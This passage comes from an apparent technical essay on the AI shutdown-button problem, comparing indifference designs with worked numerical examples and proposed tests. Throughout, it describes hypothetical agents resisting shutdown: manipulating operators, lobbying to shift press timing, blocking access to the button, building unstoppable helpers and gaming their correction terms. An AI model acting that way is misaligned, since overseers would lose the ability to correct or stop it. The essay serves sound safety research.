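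This is where the prediction depends on how the programmers have written U_S. Suppose the agent can open a quarry. The stone adds 4 under U_N. A careful U_S penalises whatever impact the agent leaves behind, and it counts the quarry as a loss of 6. Opening the quarry is worth

4q − 6(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 0.6. At equal weights, the agent leaves the ground alone. If the programmers multiplied U_S by ten, q would have to be above about 0.94.

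By contrast, the agent in Arbital's entry on shutdown utility functions tries to acquire all the matter in the universe to guard against an accidental restart. If U_S has that fault, gathering resources helps the agent under both functions, regardless of their weights. The same is true of a paperclip function paired with a staple function, since paperclips and staples both require raw material. Taylor's prediction is therefore more likely to hold when both functions reward consuming resources than when the shutdown function works well.

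A penalty on leftover impact also affects how the agent holds its resources. Suppose rented machinery adds only 3 under U_N because of the rent, and returning it loses 1 under U_S. Renting is then worth 3q − (1 − q), which is positive for any q above 0.25. With equal weights, the agent rents the machines and doesn't dig the quarry.

| q | Largest loss it accepts in order to wait | Asset it buys | Does it open the quarry? |
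|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Truck | No |
| 0.7 | 3 | Truck | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | Moulds | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Moulds | Yes |

### Repairing the circuit breaker

Waiting for the button helps only if the agent can see what happens to the button. Hobson's forum post *Stop buttons and causal graphs* illustrates this with a machine that has to fill a cauldron. The machine can press its own stop button, break the button and then fill the cauldron, or simply fill the cauldron. Hobson then adds a broken circuit breaker, which keeps the stop button from working until somebody repairs the breaker. The machine can make that repair before starting on the cauldron.

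A machine with a compensation term assigns no value to repairing the circuit breaker. Hobson's alternative treats the button as a fixed fact of nature with a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. This machine has no reason to spend effort pressing or breaking the button, but it will accept a small penalty to repair the breaker or to find out whether someone has pressed the button. After a reader pointed out that the design already existed, Hobson replied that he had reinvented it independently. He has since marked the post as obsolete because the machine makes the wrong side bets about the button.

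The fuel example shows the size of the penalty. If the circuit breaker is broken, the agent has to commit without knowing the button's state, and its best choice is worth 10 × max(q, 1 − q). Repairing the breaker lets it wait and get 10 − c. If waiting loses nothing, the agent will give up as much as 10 × min(q, 1 − q) for the repair, which is 5 at equal weights and nothing when q is 1. Any loss from waiting is subtracted from that amount.

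Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make such repairs, and here the agent makes them although nobody wrote that behaviour into its goals. *Human Control* draws the same contrast between the designs, noting that an agent with a compensation term may have no incentive to preserve equipment it uses only for shutting down, while the fixed-weight agent prepares for either instruction.

The agent has this incentive only for the path from the button to itself. Suppose the screen the operators use to monitor the agent breaks. Repairing it would help them decide whether to press, but the agent gives no weight to the worlds where their decision affects the button. So although the agent will give up 5 to be well informed itself, the button gives it no reason to give up anything to keep the operators well informed. *Human Control* likewise finds that the design gives the agent no reason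 to inform the human properly.

Hobson notices that the agent behaves oddly around the button. It ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the button go down. If people leave the button on the floor, the agent won't take care to avoid treading on it.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Neth points out that Rob might communicate with Alice over a noisy line and hear "yes" when she said "no". In the version of the hotel example where Rob is more confident, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. If Rob misheard one answer in fifty, asking would be worth about 39.7, so he would book without asking.

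The fixed-weight agent has a similar limit. Suppose there is no leak and the agent reads the button correctly 85 per cent of the time, in either state. Following the reading is worth 8.5, and ignoring it is worth 10 × max(q, 1 − q). At equal weights the agent follows the reading. At q = 0.9, ignoring it is worth 9, so the agent finishes the task whatever the reading. Even when it sees the button go down, it treats a false alarm as more likely than a real press, because the false alarm has a weight of 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 and the real press has a weight of 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. In this example the agent obeys the button only if its reading is right more often than the larger of the two weights.

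A larger loss under U_S for ignoring a press would make the agent obey again. In this case the loss would have to be above about 16 instead of 10, and the agent would then also stop for false alarms. The agent has its own reason to improve the reading, since at q = 0.9 a perfect reading would raise its expected utility from 9 to 10.

An agent's doubts about its own reasoning have the same effect as a bad reading. Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best action. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced AI won't be certain of this, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general and an AI could realise that its own machinery might fail. For any such doubt, however small, there is some situation in which the agent does better by refusing free information. Neth adds that agents with other decision rules, such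 as those that give special weight to the worst case, sometimes avoid information too. In the fuel example, a slight doubt wouldn't change the agent's mind when it stands to gain 5 by seeing the button, but it would at q = 0.99, where the gain is only 0.1.

### Looking at the die early

An agent that could see the hidden die before t would know which utility function applied without waiting for the button, and could use the fuel before any leaked. With q at 0.5 and c at 4, waiting is worth 6 and knowing the result now is worth 10, so the agent would give up to 4 for an early look. If c were above 5, the agent would otherwise commit without knowing the result, which is worth 5, so the early look would also be worth 5.

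The agent would almost always find a blank die and then have no reason to prefer one action over another. This doesn't deter it from looking, because its utility in those worlds is 0 whatever it gives up to look. An agent that has been working normally therefore has an incentive to do something that will almost certainly leave its behaviour undetermined.

Designers could remove the opportunity by having the mechanism throw the die only at t, ideally with a quantum measurement like the one Armstrong wanted for his detonator. The agent would then have nothing to inspect before t. After t it gains nothing by looking, because once it has seen the button, its best action is the same whether or not the die is blank. This is the first of Skyrms's two cases in which information has no value.

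### Moving the button's moment

The agent may also try to bring t forward. Suppose the leak lowers the final score by 1 for every day the agent waits. If t is four days away, persuading the operators to decide a day early raises its score by 1. If t is ten days away, the agent won't wait and settles for 5. Moving t to two days from now would raise its score to 8.

Sometimes the agent prefers a later t. Suppose its machines will keep running after a press unless it finishes their safety software, which will take two more days, and U_S counts runaway machines as a loss of 1,000. If the operators plan to decide tomorrow, delaying them by a day is worth about 500 at equal weights. Whether it prefers an earlier or later t, the agent has an interest in how long people watch it before they decide.

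None of this breaks the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the button. An agent that talks its operators into an early review is neither causing a press nor preventing one. The requirements don't mention timing, because the three-step model fixes it in advance. For a real machine, somebody would have to keep the schedule out of the agent's reach as carefully as the die. (If people can press the button at any time, there is no single moment for the agent to wait for or to move.)

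### The price of a wrong weight

The agent calculates the value of information from its weights, which needn't be close to the real chance of a press. Suppose people press the button once in a hundred times, while q is 0.5 and c is 4. The agent waits and gets 6, but committing to the task would have averaged 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. An agent that used the true probability would accept a loss of at most 0.1 to wait.

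Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that knowing more clearly how far AI systems would resist shutdown would help people judge whether to accept that loss. In this example, the loss is 3.9 out of 9.9. The agent also fails the fifth requirement, to maximise U_N in everything except shutdown, because before t it does much less for U_N than it could.

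Raising q to 0.99 removes this loss, because the agent will then give up at most 0.1 to wait, so it starts on the task immediately. It still writes software that stops the machines at the construction site, since that only requires q to be below about 0.9999. But it will also give up at most 0.1 to repair the circuit breaker, and in the fuel example it obeys the button only if its reading is right more than 99 per cent of the time. With stakes like these, the programmers can't make the agent quick to start work without also making it careless about the signal.

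The weight can also be wrong in the other direction. If q is 0.99 but people actually press the button half the time, the agent commits to the task and averages 5, when waiting would have averaged 6. This loss of 1 is smaller than the earlier loss of 3.9, but every failure happens after someone has pressed the button, when the agent has already burned the fuel it needed to shut down safely.

### What the operators have to judge at t

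The delay is useful to the people in charge of the button if U_S counts the harms that worry them. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent wants to drug people to make them satisfied. If U_S treats drugging people as a serious loss, the fixed-weight agent has a strong reason to wait until t, and pressing the button then stops it before it has drugged anyone. If U_S ignores the harm, the agent's two functions don't conflict, and it starts at once. The delay is wasted if the signal is unreliable, because the agent may not act on the instruction it waited for.

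Gathering resources is less welcome. The agent does all of it before t, when the button can't yet stop it, and favours resources that are useful for any purpose. If the button then isn't pressed, the agent uses everything it has collected to pursue U_N, the function the programmers don't trust. An agent without the fixed weights might have gathered as much, but it would have put more of it into moulds and finished work, which are less useful for resisting anyone.

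The delay also deprives the operators of evidence. They have to decide at t whether U_N is acceptable, and the agent's important decisions would be the best evidence, but the fixed-weight agent leaves many of them until after t. An agent with a sound U_N and one with a disastrous U_N could both spend the time before t buying trucks and storing fuel, and look much the same from outside. They would differ in what they plan to do if the button is not pressed. Each agent already has such a plan, so the operators could ask to read it, but the button gives the agent no incentive to explain it clearly.

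## How the fixed-weight design goes wrong and how to check for it

Taylor presented the fixed-weight design with two reasons for rejecting it. Both start from the hidden die, which controls the button on two rare results. The agent cares only about worlds with one of those results, where the button's state has nothing to do with what people want, even though in nearly all real worlds it depends almost entirely on what people want. Taylor gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

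### Bad bets

Result a holds the button up and result b pushes it down, regardless of what people want. The agent therefore accepts any bet that would look good if people's intentions were unrelated to the button. Taylor suggests that another agent with more conventional beliefs might offer it such bets.

Suppose a ticket pays 10, under U_N and U_S alike, if people's intention and the button's state disagree. Let r be the probability that people want to press. If the die shows a, the ticket pays when they want to press, and if it shows b, the ticket pays when they don't. To the agent it is worth

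q × r × 10 + (1 − q) × (1 − r) × 10.

At q = 0.5 this comes to 5, whatever r is. The ticket actually pays only if the die overrules people, which happens with probability ε × r + ε × (1 − r) = ε. If ε is one in a million, the average payout is 0.00001, so an agent that buys the ticket for 4 almost always loses 4. The agent also values the opposite ticket, which pays if intention and button agree, at 5. It would therefore sell that ticket for 6 and almost always have to pay out 10.

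The same error can do damage on a site where nobody sells tickets. Suppose there is a gas leak one day in a hundred, and the operators press the button only when a gauge that the agent can't see shows a leak. Anyone else who saw the button go down would be nearly certain that there was gas in the building. The agent acts for the worlds where the die pushed the button down, leak or no leak, so it still puts the chance of gas at one in a hundred. Ventilating the building before it stops the motors would lose 1 under U_S, and a spark in the gas would lose 50. On the agent's reckoning the spark is an expected loss of only 0.5, so it skips the ventilation. It obeys the operators but ignores what their press implies about the building. (If it sees them running for the gate, it does learn from that, because people run from leaks in the worlds it cares about too.)

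A designer can check for bad bets by offering a simulated agent both tickets before t. An agent with accurate expectations would pay almost nothing for the first and almost 10 for the second. A fixed-weight agent with equal weights would pay 5 for either.

For decisions that don't look like bets, the designer can calculate each plan's value twice, once with do(press) and once given an ordinary press, and do the same for an unpressed button. In the gas example, stopping the motors without ventilation scores −0.5 with do(press) and about −50 given an ordinary press. A large gap is a warning, but to know which figure to trust, the designer also has to ask who made the button depend on the other event. In the example with the coin and the arm, which also has a gap, do(·) gives the right answer because the agent itself made the button depend on the coin. In the gas example, the ordinary conditional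 is right because people made the button depend on the leak.

### Prevented resistance

Taylor credits the second problem to Yudkowsky. Suppose the die shows a and people want to stop the agent. They push the button and nothing happens, so they try something else (bombs, in Taylor's version). By then the agent has seen the button stay up and is pursuing U_N, and the bombs would ruin its work.

This sequence of events is extremely rare, but half of the agent's utility function is about the worlds where it can occur. Let the chance that people want to press be 0.2, and let their next measure lower U_N by 10. At q = 0.5, the agent expects to lose

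0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1

to their resistance. It therefore gains 1 by manipulating people so that they never take the next measure. If the manipulation itself loses 0.5 under both functions, the agent comes out 0.5 ahead and goes through with it.

The agent has to manipulate people before it knows the result of the die roll, so the manipulation happens in ordinary worlds as well. If the agent charms or frightens people until they no longer want to press the button, the chance of a real press falls from 0.2 to 0. The agent isn't aiming at that result and gives it no weight, but that doesn't help the people at the button. The agent might instead put a guard on the power cable without changing what people want. The button would still work, but people would have no backup if it broke.

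Armstrong describes the same problem in *The best value indifference method so far*, along with the reverse case, where the button goes down by itself and people may resist because they wanted the agent to carry on. With the same numbers, the chance of this after a b is 0.8. If they would restart the agent, and U_S counts a restart as a loss of 5, preventing the restart is worth (1 − q) × 0.8 × 5 to the agent, or 2 at equal weights.

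Changing q doesn't remove both incentives. Preventing sabotage gains 2q, and preventing a restart gains 4(1 − q). If either kind of manipulation loses 0.5, the first is worthwhile when q is above 0.25 and the second when q is below 0.875, so at least one is worthwhile at every value of q.

Taylor considers it brittle and unrealistic to tell people not to resist if the button fails. Suppose wiring faults stop the button one time in a thousand, while the hidden mechanism stops it one time in a million. An operator whose button fails should then think a wiring fault is a thousand times more likely to be the cause than the mechanism, and the agent could also have sabotaged the button. An operator following the instruction would stand back anyway, even though the agent may well be dangerous.

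The agent also has to believe that people will comply with the instruction. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody won't, its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.1, and any manipulation that loses less than 0.1 is still worthwhile. If the next measure would lower U_N by 1,000 instead of 10, the expected loss rises to 10. The people with the bombs also may not have received the instruction.

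To check for this problem, a designer could run the agent in two simulations that are identical except that people can cut the power if the button fails in one and have no fallback in the other. Any difference in how the agent treats people before t is a response to the threat of resistance. The designer should also count how often people press the button in each simulation. If they press it less often when they can cut the power, the agent is suppressing real presses as a side effect. Finding no difference rules out the problem only for the forms of resistance that the designer simulated.

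### Carelessness around the button

Hobson's machine in *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which ignores a hand moving towards its button, makes another bad bet of this kind. Suppose the operators announce in the morning that they will press the button at noon. Lowering a crane beforehand would lose 1 under U_N and save 6 under U_S. At q = 0.9, the agent compares a weighted loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with a weighted saving of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and leaves the crane up, although the saving is now almost certain. It can correctly predict from the announcement that the operators intend to press, but its weights stay fixed. Armstrong complains that the design fails to separate learning what people intend, which is presumably harmless, from influencing it.

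The accidental presses that Hobson noticed can also lose far more utility than the agent gains by risking them. For example, the button might be on the floor, and a short cut past it might gain the agent 0.01 under U_N but carry a 30 per cent chance of stepping on it. The agent only cares about worlds in which its foot has no effect on the button, so it takes the short cut. In three runs out of ten, it switches itself off and loses a task worth 10. It is just as likely to park a truck where it blocks people from reaching the button. The 2015 requirements rule out a reason to press or block the button, and the agent has none, but they don't require it to avoid doing either by accident.

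Adding a penalty for touching the button to both utility functions would stop the agent from stepping on it. This works because the agent can also touch the button in the forced worlds, even though touching it there changes nothing. The penalty would not cover the truck unless the designers had anticipated trucks.

The agent also has a reason to keep people away from the button. In the fuel example, with no leak, it would give up as much as 5 units of utility for a clear view of the button, but it places no value on people being able to reach it. People standing nearby might block the camera or cut its wire, so the agent would prefer a button in a locked room with a camera to one on an open panel. A designer can test for both faults by putting the button on the agent's shortest route, then moving it to a place where operators sometimes block the view.

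### Certainty about the die

If an agent is certain that the die is blank, it has no preferences left, because it gets the same reward in every world where neither forcing event happens, as Armstrong explains in *Translation "counterfactual"*. The agent could become certain of a blank die without ever inspecting the mechanism.

For example, a planner might estimate the value of each plan by simulating 10,000 random futures. If ε is one in a million, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that any of those futures contains a die that isn't blank. If none does, every plan scores 0. The designers can avoid this by having the planner simulate only forced worlds, weighted by q and 1 − q.

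Partial evidence instead shifts the effective weights. Suppose the part that holds the button up engages shortly before t with a click that the agent would hear nine times in ten, while the part that pushes the button down is silent. In nearly every real run the agent hears nothing. If the weights start equal, the silence cuts the weight on U_N from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves the weight on U_S at 0.5, so the agent behaves as if q were 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. The two parts must therefore be equally hard to detect, and designers should compare the agent's plans before and after any sound, current or delay that might reveal either part.

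### Giving some weight to ordinary worlds

Taylor traces both the carelessness and the loss of preferences to the fact that the agent ignores most of the real probability, which leaves it with strange beliefs about how the button and people's behaviour are related. A larger ε wouldn't help, since it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The designers could instead give worlds with a blank die a little weight, w, and score them with the plain switch. But the plain switch brings back the incentive to interfere. In the running example with shutdown worth 4, leaving the button alone beats blocking it by 0.5 under fixed weights, while under the plain switch blocking wins by 1.5. The mixed agent leaves the button alone only if

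(1 − w) × 0.5 > w × 1.5,

so w must be below 0.25. Even at that limit, the agent would pay about 3.75 for the ticket on disagreement. And if blocking the button loses only 0.1 under U_N instead of 1, w has to be below about 0.02, at which point the agent's bets are nearly as bad as before. The agent can't care much about what really happens to its button without also caring about controlling it.

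Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that doesn't hold the button in place from outside, but was unsure whether one exists. Armstrong and Hobson each tried to find one.

### Armstrong's correction to the agent's aims

Armstrong's proposal lets the agent keep accurate beliefs about the button and adjusts which utility function it follows. Before each action, the agent calculates how much it expects the action to shift the probability of each function, then cancels that expected shift. Later evidence can still change the probabilities, so the agent can learn from seeing a hand move towards the button.

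In Armstrong's example, the chance of a press starts at one half, and the agent does something that raises it to three quarters. The correction keeps the chance of each utility function at one half:

| | Button pressed | Button not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues U_S | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent pursues U_N | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The agent gains nothing by causing the button to be pressed, and it bets accurately about the button. The old lottery trick also fails. If the agent arranges for U_N to apply only when it wins a one-in-a-million prize, the correction gives it a nearly equal mixture of U_N and U_S whenever it loses, so winning is no more valuable than before.

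But in a third of the cases where people press the button, the agent carries on with U_N. An agent that alarms people makes a press more likely, and the design then lets it ignore some of those presses. Armstrong concedes that the agent may not follow exactly the reward that people want it to follow. He replies that this should usually discourage it from shifting the probabilities, since it does better when people agree with its goal, and that if it later manipulates people into agreeing, this on average only undoes its earlier manipulation. Such a mismatch may be tolerable in an agent that is learning what people value, but in a shutdown button it breaks the first requirement and also brings back the problem of resistance. People who have pressed the button and see the agent still working will try to unplug it, and this now happens in a quarter of all worlds instead of a few in a million.

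### Hobson's point on the Pareto frontier

Hobson wanted to find a suitable policy from probabilities and utilities alone. He gave each policy two scores, the expected U_N it earns in worlds where the button stays up and the expected U_S it earns in worlds where the button goes down. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies for which no alternative raises one score without lowering the other. It runs from a policy that keeps the button up and puts everything into U_N to one that makes sure the button goes down and puts everything into U_S. Choosing between policies at random makes the frontier continuous. Hobson argued that there must be a point between the two ends where the agent would give up nothing to make the button more or less likely to go down, and he proposed using the policy at that point.

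In the running example, with shutdown worth 4, the scores are:

| Policy | U_N, button up | U_S, button down | Total if U_S counts 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 2 | **10** |
| Block the button | 8.1 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Have it pressed | 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

When U_S is multiplied by 2.5, shutdown and the task are each worth 10, and leaving the button alone is the best option. The plain switch needs the same balance, but its programmers had to guess the weight in advance, whereas here the search for a policy determines it. Because a policy includes everything the agent builds, the calculation also covers helpers.

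Hobson later called the whole approach irreparably flawed because of the following example. Suppose people press the button half the time, and a coin decides whether the agent receives ten paperclips, which U_N counts, or ten staples, which U_S counts. The agent could build a machine that sets the coin according to the button, so that it gets paperclips if the button stays up and staples if it goes down. This is a sensible way to prepare for either decision. The agent could also build a machine that sets the *button* according to the coin, which takes the decision away from people. With either machine, half the worlds have an unpressed button and paperclips, the other half have a pressed button and staples, and the agent scores 10 instead of an average of 5. A method based only on actions, probabilities and utilities can't distinguish the two machines, so it can't allow the first and rule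 out the second. Hobson concluded that the agent has to use the direction of cause and effect.

The fixed-weight agent passes this test. If something holds the button in place, the first machine still delivers the right material and is worth 10, while the second can't influence the coin and is worth 5. A reader's comment on *Double indifference is better indifference* likewise names do(·) as the only known fix for the related trick with ten units of material. But do(·) rejects the second machine by cutting every connection that leads into the button, including the one from people's reasons for pressing it. Hobson's example shows that a fix needs information about causes, but not that the agent has to discard that much. Armstrong's correction has faults, but it discards less.

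### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can be indifferent to its button and still leave people unable to judge when to press it. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* includes that judgement in its definition of a safe agent. Its model has the same three steps as the 2015 model, but it separates the agent's second decision from the shutdown, because an agent may try to obey after its first decision has already created a helper that nobody can stop.

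A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient. If something sets the human's request to "shut down", the agent and all its helpers shut down with probability 1.
2. It ensures vigilance. With probability 1 the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent carried on.
3. It is cautious. If the system shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least zero, the neutral level.

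A human who asks for shutdown too often, or even always, still counts as vigilant. Without the third condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human wouldn't dare to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy always gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. If carrying on would be worse for the human than shutdown, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. So on average the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down, and shutting down is no worse than neutral by the third condition.

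They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. A non-obstructive agent would do the human no more harm than shutting down would, even if the human's values and requests changed, as long as the change left them vigilant. This is stronger than doing what the human wants now, because an agent could correctly guess the human's present wishes and still disobey if the human changed their mind.

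The definition leaves room for manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. The human is better off overall, so a vigilant human needn't ask for shutdown. Soares and colleagues would not have accepted this, because their requirements concern the agent's incentives. But a definition based on behaviour makes testing easier, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function.

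### What the theorems guarantee

*Human Control* treats both indifference designs as path-specific objectives and explains the difference between them with an imagined copy of the later events. In the copy, a request that the agent can't influence replaces the real one, and the agent plans for what would follow. The imagined request is always "carry on" with a compensation term, but it is sometimes "carry on" and sometimes "shut down" with causal indifference.

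This difference leads to different guarantees, both of which need a suitable value of k, the penalty in U_S for failing to shut down. The weak form of shutdown instructability in the table requires obedience only to requests the human actually makes under the agent's policy, so it doesn't cover what would happen if somebody made an unexpected one.

| | Compensation term | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
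| Guarantee | Weak shutdown instructability | Full shutdown instructability |
| Assumption about vigilance | Every first decision that is best under U_N leaves the human vigilant | Every optimal policy does so once k is large enough |
| Assumption about obedience | Every such first decision leaves obedience possible | At least one policy is obedient |
| Assumption about caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough |
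| Assumption about requests | Both answers have some chance under every policy | None |

Causal indifference needs no assumption about the chance of each request because do(·) sets the request directly, even one that the human would never make. Its weaker assumptions are an advantage over the compensation term. But the first assumption is much the same in both columns, and Taylor's second problem puts it in doubt. Neither theorem proves that an indifferent agent leaves people vigilant.

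The appendix gives a counterexample. An operator is equally likely to prefer that the agent shut down or carry on. If the agent doesn't interfere, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they prefer it. The agent can manipulate the operator first, in which case an operator who would prefer shutdown asks for it only half the time. Manipulation also slightly increases the agent's ordinary reward, regardless of how it affects the request.

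Under either design the agent manipulates the operator, however small that amount is, and then does exactly what the operator asks. The operator loses 4 when the agent carries on against their real preference. If they gain 1 when it carries on as they would wish (an invented figure), an operator whom the agent left alone would average 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The manipulated operator averages

0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5,

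which is worse than shutting the system down at the start. The agent in this example has no fear of bombs. It manipulates people because doing so helps a little with its task, much as a chatbot that earns reward for long conversations might learn to flatter. Blocking the path through the button leaves that motive alone.

A designer could add tests based on the three conditions to the earlier ones. To test obedience, the designer issues shutdown requests at moments when no operator would, and checks whether every helper stops as well. To test caution, the designer shuts the system down without warning and measures whether people end up below the neutral level. Vigilance is harder to test. The designer could compare the operators' decisions with those of equally well-informed people who have never dealt with the agent, but somebody has to judge which decisions were right. The definition also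 requires vigilance with probability 1, which no finite number of trials can establish.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward only among policies that satisfy the three conditions. If any such policy exists, the algorithm finds a shutdown-instructable one. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and programmers who could specify that function would have little need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, and rewarding actions whose effects are small or reversible. They leave the question of how close these come to vigilance and caution to future work.

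## Repeated presses, learning agents and successors

The compensation formula and the hidden die each allow for one press, at a time known in advance. Operators of a real machine would want to be able to press the button at any time. By then the machine's prospects might have changed, and it might have learned new habits or built helpers.

### A correction for every history

Suppose an agent with a compensation term starts a ten-day task. The task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, so the programmers add 6 to U_S for a press on any of the ten days. If good luck on the third day makes the task worth 30, the correction of 6 is now too small, and the agent has the same reason to block the button as an agent with a plain switch.

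Soares and colleagues note that the agent therefore needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history (everything that has happened up to a possible press). The right correction is 26 after the good luck, but would be −2 if a setback had lowered the task's worth to 2.

Each bonus also has to allow for later presses, because somebody who leaves the button alone on the third day may press it on the fourth. The agent can work this out backwards from the last day, when a press is worth exactly as much as carrying on under U_N. On the day before, the agent therefore expects the same U_N value whether or not somebody presses the button on the last day. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the agent always plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

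### Calculating the correction at the moment of the press

Holtman builds such a correction into an agent that earns a reward at every step instead of one score at the end. It earns rewards under a function R_N before the press and under R_S afterwards. In the step when the button goes down, it also receives

(value of continuing from this state under R_N) − (value of continuing from this state under R_S).

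Both values start from the state of the world when the button is pressed. The 2015 formula instead starts from the agent's earlier action and calculates the expected value given that nobody presses the button.

In the car factory, an agent with a plain switch lobbied for a later press. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of influence tested, and it switched to electric cars when people pressed the button after the sixth step.

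Holtman also ran a version of the 2015 formula in the simulator. The simulated agent predicts perfectly, so just before a press it is certain that the press will happen, and the formula then requires an average over impossible worlds, which is undefined. Holtman replaced the undefined value with 0, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. When he removed the formula's conditions about pressing, the agent behaved well at low influence but lobbied for an earlier press at high influence. This formula still went back one step and counted nine petrol cars from that step at 2 each under R_N and −2 each under R_S, which gave the agent an unearned bonus of 36. Earlier rewards counted for more, so the agent gained by bringing the press forward.

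The simulator also reproduced the gamble with an arm that presses the button after a loss. A win produced 20 cars instead of the usual 10, and a loss produced none. The agent with the 2015 formula gambled at every win probability tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected agent never gambled when the probability was below 0.5. With better odds it did gamble, and it also built the arm, because building it used no resources. If the arm did use resources, the agent would take the same gamble without it.

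### What the proof covers

Holtman proves that before the press the agent acts exactly like one that has only R_N, and from the press onwards like one that has only R_S. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The agent's best action always leaves its reward function unchanged.
2. The rewards don't depend on which function the agent holds.
3. Nothing else in the world reacts to which function the agent holds.

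According to Arbital, an agent that expects to recalculate its correction won't keep its shutdown function. Holtman proves that his agent has a reason to keep R_S as long as a press has some chance of happening. Suppose that after a press an agent with R_S intact could earn 4, while one with a corrupted copy would earn only 1, as measured by the original R_S. The correction subtracts 4 in both cases, because it refers to an agent with R_S intact. If continuing under R_N is worth N, keeping R_S is worth 4 + N − 4 = N, and corrupting it is worth 1 + N − 4 = N − 3.

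The agent has no such reason to protect its equipment. If it loses the tools it needs after a press, even an agent with R_S intact could earn only 1. The correction then subtracts 1, so the total is again N.

A large enough offer can outweigh even the agent's incentive to keep its reward function. In one simulation, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied for delay. With an added penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A very large penalty is also dangerous, because the agent might build elaborate defences against meteorites or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its code.

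### Neglected equipment and unstoppable helpers

In the simulations, the agent does not prepare for the press. In one run, it could have saved its electric-car line from a later breakdown by giving up one petrol car. It did not, so it made electric cars for only three steps after the press and then stood idle. In another run, it stopped production just before the press to improve the petrol line and never used the improvement.

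Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs for at least minimally successful shutdown behaviour. He subtracts 10,000 from the pre-press reward whenever an agent with R_S could not earn at least 5 from the current state. The same penalty applies in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its bonus, so a press doesn't cancel the penalty. With this addition, the agent gave up the car to protect the electric line.

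The agent could also build a helper to run a second petrol-car line. The corrected agent was indifferent between a helper that obeyed a stop signal and an equally expensive one that ignored it. With the new penalty, it chose the helper that obeyed. It made the same choice with nine tenths of the correction and no penalty, but it also lobbied a little for delay.

None of these measures covers a helper that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop, because the agents may later want to give the helpers different work. This is plausible for an agent that is unsure of its plans, but Holtman has not proved it, and his claim to meet the fourth requirement depends on it.

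The agent will also still interfere with the button for a small gain. It pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised that step's production by 1 per cent, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes making the button harder to interfere with. For example, people could regularly send the agent a cryptographically signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat a missing permission as a press. To disable this button, it would have to forge the signature or attack the people's control centre. He adds that an agent can meet all six requirements and still lobby for other reasons, as a later paper of his shows.

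### Sabotage that happens only in the calculation

While looking for a proof, Holtman found that dropping the third assumption gives the agent a strange incentive. After a press, the agent still holds the combined reward function, but the correction is calculated for an imagined agent that holds only R_S. The real agent can build a device that checks which function is in the agent's memory and slows electric-car production if it finds R_S alone. The device never slows production in the real world, but it lowers the value calculated for the imagined agent, which the correction subtracts.

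Suppose the real agent can earn 4 after a press and the device reduces the imagined agent's earnings to 1. A press is then worth 4 + N − 1 = N + 3. In the simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an early press, again because the shutdown value is subtracted.

Holtman's repair changes the imagined agent so that it stores the same combined function as the real agent but acts on R_S. The device can no longer distinguish the two agents, and the proof requires only that the agent's best actions preserve its reward function.

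### Ten moments with fixed weights

Taylor's fixed-weight design has one moment, t. The following extension to ten moments is not hers, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

A designer could give the hidden die more sides. One result would hold the button up throughout, and ten others would each push it down at a different moment. Suppose that, at every moment the agent reaches with the button still up, a press has a weight of 0.1. The weight on "never pressed" is then

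0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

The designer may have meant 0.1 as a small allowance for shutdown, but the agent gives shutdown 65 per cent of its total weight.

In the fuel example, the agent can either finish the task or take down the cranes, and the right choice is worth 10. Suppose each moment of waiting lowers the final score by 0.6. With one moment and q = 0.9, the agent waits, because it accepts a loss of up to 1. With ten moments, starting the task immediately is worth 3.5 and taking down the cranes immediately is worth 6.5. By its weights, the agent expects to wait through about 6.5 moments, so waiting is worth 10 − 6.5 × 0.6 = 6.1. The agent therefore takes down the cranes before anyone has had a chance to press the button.

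The designer could instead put 0.9 on "never pressed" over the whole period. A press then has a weight of about 0.0105 at each moment. The agent will wait a moment only if that loses it less than about 0.105, so it starts the task at once. It would also give up very little to see any single press clearly.

Another option is to reset the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 before each moment and have the agent consider only the next possible press. The agent then disagrees with its later self. Before the first moment, it gives no weight to a press at the second moment, so it wants to start the task as soon as the first has passed. Then the reset gives the second moment a weight of 0.1, and the agent again prefers to wait. An agent that doesn't foresee this waits ten times and ends with 4 if nobody presses the button.

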